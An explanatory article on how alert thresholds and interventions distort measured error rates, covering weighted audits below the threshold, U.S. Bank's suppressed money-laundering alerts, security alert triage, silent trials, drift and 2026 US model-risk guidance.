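*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) describes a harder case, predicting recovery after cardiac arrest. Once doctors withdraw life support, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. A model trained with those deaths labelled as failures to recover may repeat the doctors' errors. If doctors then withdraw life support because the model predicts no recovery, the patient's death will appear to confirm the prediction, even if the patient could have recovered.

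### When a correct alert looks false

Successful interventions distort the figures in the other direction. Suppose police protect 100 flagged women, 40 of whom would otherwise have been attacked again, and the protection prevents 30 of those attacks. The records show 10 attacks, so the flag seems to have a PPV of 10%, even though 40% of the women were in danger. An official who raises the threshold because of that figure would withdraw protection that was preventing attacks.

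It helps to judge a flag by evidence that the response can't change. For the postnatal message, that would be the blood pressure the nurse measured rather than whether the woman later had a seizure. Sometimes no such evidence exists. For the cardiac arrest patients, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is certain. Where it isn't, the paper uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. These guesses are imperfect, and the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

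### Why weighting the old records isn't enough

Statisticians can correct part of the problem by treating it as missing data. If reviewers opened one in ten cases of a certain kind, each reviewed case can be given a weight of ten. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines these weights with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. The correction assumes that the recorded data explain which cases were reviewed.

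That assumption often fails. A judge, for example, may act on something the algorithm has no record of, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then support only a range of answers. A precise estimate also requires every kind of case to have had some chance of review. A strict threshold gives the cases below it no chance, so there are no reviewed cases to weight. A random audit gives those cases a known chance of review.

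### How much can 1,000 audited cases show?

Suppose the agency closed 100,000 cases without review. It draws 1,000 of them at random, investigates each as thoroughly as a flagged case, and finds two true ones. Two in 1,000 is 0.2%, which implies about 200 misses. With only two finds, though, the exact binomial method puts the true rate anywhere between 0.024% and 0.72% (a 95% interval), or roughly 24 to 720 misses. The agency caught 300 cases above the threshold, so its sensitivity is

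300 ÷ (300 + 200) = 60%

but it could lie between 29% and 93%. Even a sample with no true cases would leave room for about 370 misses.

A larger sample narrows the interval, and so can sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where the misses should be concentrated if the score ranks cases at all well. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 closed cases lie in that strip. The agency samples 200 of them and 800 of the other 98,000, and finds 20 true cases in the strip and none elsewhere. Each sampled case from the strip gets a weight of ten (2,000 ÷ 200) and each of the others a weight of about 122 (98,000 ÷ 800), so the estimate is again 200 misses. Without the weights, the agency would apply the sample's rate of 20 in 1,000 to all the closed cases and estimate 2,000.

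| Audit | True cases found | Estimated misses | 95% interval | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 2 | 200 | 24 to 720 | 29–93% |
| 4,000 at random | 8 | 200 | 86 to 394 | 43–78% |
| 200 near the threshold, 800 elsewhere | 20 | 200 | about 125 to 660 | 31–71% |

For the same number of reviews, the weighted audit rules out the lowest estimates of missed cases. It barely reduces the highest plausible estimate, because even if reviewers find no misses in 800 of the 98,000 cases outside the strip, there could still be about 450 among them. If the agency had taken all 1,000 cases from the strip, it would have learned nothing about the rest. The postnatal message scored 0.34, so a clinic that audited only scores between 0.60 and 0.70 would never have found it. Errors like this, where the model lacks the decisive fact, can occur at any score.

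These intervals are also valid only if auditors recognise every true case. If they recognise 80%, the estimate of 200 should be 250. Mixing the audited cases into the ordinary queue, with the scores hidden, would at least stop auditors from assuming that a low-scoring case is harmless.

Such an audit costs more than it saves on the cases it finds, according to the cost rule. At 50 per review and 5,000 per missed case, the first audit in the table costs 50,000 and saves 10,000. It is worth the money only if the agency is prepared to make changes when the estimate is bad.

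### The bank that stopped testing

Banks must look for money laundering and send the authorities a suspicious activity report when they find signs of it. Software flags unusual transactions, and investigators examine the alerts. In the industry, "below-the-line testing" means checking a sample from just under the alert threshold.

In the best-documented example, which ended in a criminal case, U.S. Bank set its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month and capped the six queries that generated the most. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, describes the practice in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The caps allowed the bank to employ fewer investigators. It had about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion.

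From 2007, the bank tested samples of transactions just below its limits. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) states that the tests regularly found that more than 25%, and as many as 80%, should have been reported. Employees asked for lower thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the tests in April 2012.

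The bank later re-examined the six months before it began to repair the system. That produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports, a yield of about 9%. The earlier tests may have had a higher yield, 50%, partly because they covered only cases just below the limits. Applying that 50% to everything the bank had suppressed could have overstated the number of missed cases several times over. Either yield was high enough to justify action. The bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million, and the bank itself agreed to pay FinCEN another $70 million.

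A second rule hid cases that testing the caps would not have found. For 90 days after an alert, the queries could not raise another on the same account, however suspicious the activity. A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. Muting shortened the queue, as it did with sepsis alerts, but it also hid activity that needed investigation, so an audit should also sample cases that crossed the threshold and were then silenced.

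### What share of money-laundering alerts are false?

The figure usually given for false positives is more than 95% of alerts, which *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) attributes to industry estimates. The U.S. Bank re-examination provides an official figure of about 91%, though for alerts that the bank had originally suppressed. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives a much worse example, cited by the software vendor Napier AI. One large community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine reports, or 0.1% of the alerts.

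Yields are much higher in other tasks. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) covers live alerts about money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen funds. A new system raised the yield from 61% under the old rules to 89%, while increasing the number of alerts from 211 to 302 a month. No single percentage can describe the field, so a bank that uses one as its benchmark learns little about its own threshold.

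These figures also count different things. A suspicious activity report records the bank's suspicion, and usually nobody tells the bank whether it was right. An alert that seems wrong may also just be early. Analysts in the money-mule study suggested watching some low-priority alerts for a few weeks, because the flagged accounts often turned bad within that time.

A low false-alert share also doesn't mean that few cases are missed. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review, cites a 2020 study at the Norwegian bank DNB in which a model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. The 80% can only refer to cases that somebody had identified as suspicious. According to *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), other channels should recover what its model misses, including outside tips, intelligence shared between institutions and audits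 of highly ranked activity. Tips are good at revealing kinds of crime that the model doesn't detect, but an organisation can't use them to estimate a miss rate, because nobody knows what share of missed cases leads to a tip.

### Do low-severity security alerts hide real attacks?

Corporate security teams sort alerts by severity label and often leave the lowest ones unread. Schonberg (2026), in *Alert fatigue is costing you*, reports that Intezer analysed 25 million alerts and found that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational. Intezer sells software for investigating every alert, so the finding supports its product.

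Taken at face value, the first ratio also reflects well on the severity labels, since more than 99% of confirmed incidents had a higher one. Schonberg gives a second ratio that is easy to confuse with it. On endpoints (laptops, servers and similar machines), 1.9% of low-severity alerts were real incidents. The first ratio resembles a miss rate, while the second is the share of unread alerts that were real incidents, which is what an audit below the threshold measures.

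The Hacker News (2026) mixes up the two. It says that 1% of an organisation's 450,000 annual alerts is roughly 54 missed threats, but 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. The number 54 would follow if the organisation had about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year and missed 1% of them, but the article gives no such total.

Most of the verdicts came from Intezer's software, which passed fewer than 2% of alerts to a human analyst and, according to the company, was right 98% of the time. If it wrongly classed 2% of harmless alerts as malicious, those errors alone would produce about as many "incidents" as the 1.9% it found. The memory scans are stronger evidence because they look for malicious code that is running. Of 82,000 scans, 2,600 found an active infection, and in 51% of these the security product had already marked the threat as dealt with. An organisation that trains its next model on closed tickets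 would label those machines as clean.

### Running the score in silence first

The best time to find a bad threshold is before anyone depends on it. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the software scores real cases as they arrive, but the people handling them don't see the scores. The organisation later compares the scores with what happened. Because the scores can't influence how people respond, they can't change the outcomes used to judge them. Ordinary care still affects those outcomes, however, and some cases never get a verified outcome.

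*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British evaluation, describes how a hospital trust hid the software's output from radiologists and clinicians, reviewed it afterwards, and used the results to choose the settings and write the safety case.

A silent trial also shows how long a queue a threshold would create, but not what reviewers would do with it. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial can't directly measure pathologists' workload or reporting times. The trial may have to be long if the outcome is rare. A clinic with 100 messages a day and a base rate of 1% would need about 200 days to collect the 200 known emergencies from the earlier example of a conformal limit.

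Hospitals have little guidance on how to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how teams run the trials and what they measure.

### Drift, and a record of every change

Cases change after launch, which is known as drift. The quickest signs are changes in the share of cases flagged, the spread of the scores, and the share of records with a missing field, all of which can be measured without verified outcomes. If the clinic's flags halve in the week after an app update, somebody should check whether the model still receives the baby's date of birth.

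Some drift doesn't show up in the flagged cases. Suppose fraudsters learn what triggers an alert, and the agency now catches 150 of 500 true cases instead of 300, while its false flags also fall by half. PPV stays the same, but sensitivity drops from 60% to 30%. The agency can detect this drop only by reviewing cases from below the threshold. A sample of 1,000 of them would contain 3.5 true cases on average instead of two. Chance often produces a difference that small, so the agency has to pool several rounds of audits.

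*Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), from Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, describes how banks there handle these tasks. One bank gives each alert a second score from a machine-learning model. Staff review the high-risk alerts, the software closes the low-risk ones, and people check a sample of those closed. The bank tracks the percentage that the software closed wrongly. Banks generally reviewed their systems every 12 to 24 months, and some also did so after events such as a surge in alerts or a new product.

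Another bank records the discussions and reasons behind its decisions, and a committee approves changes to thresholds. A useful entry would give the old and new values, the date, the expected effect on missed cases and workload, and who approved the change. Without the date, nobody can tell whether alerts fell because the activity under review changed or because the settings did. The entry should also include the reasons, as the case of U.S. Bank shows. Its chief compliance officer removed references to the alert caps from a presentation meant for the chief executive.

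### What supervisors ask of American banks

On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes sound practice as comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitoring the model as customers and products change, and documenting it. It recommends the same checks for a vendor's model, even when the bank can't see the code. It doesn't specifically mention auditing cases below a threshold, although a comparison with outcomes is badly incomplete without such audits.

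OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the regulator of national banks, states that it sets no enforceable standards and that ignoring it will not bring supervisory criticism. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, so it does not cover a language model that sorts alerts, and it also excludes simple fixed rules with no statistical basis. The notice withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering and promised a request for information about banks' use of AI.

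The anti-money-laundering law that U.S. Bank broke still applies. On 7 April 2026, FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' programmes, which Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) describes as a shift from following processes towards measurable effectiveness. Independent audits would remain compulsory, but according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*, auditors should not substitute their own judgment for the bank's decisions about risk. An auditor could respect that limit and still count the reportable cases in a random sample from below the threshold, because the count is a measurement. Under the proposal, the bank would decide whether to accept that number.
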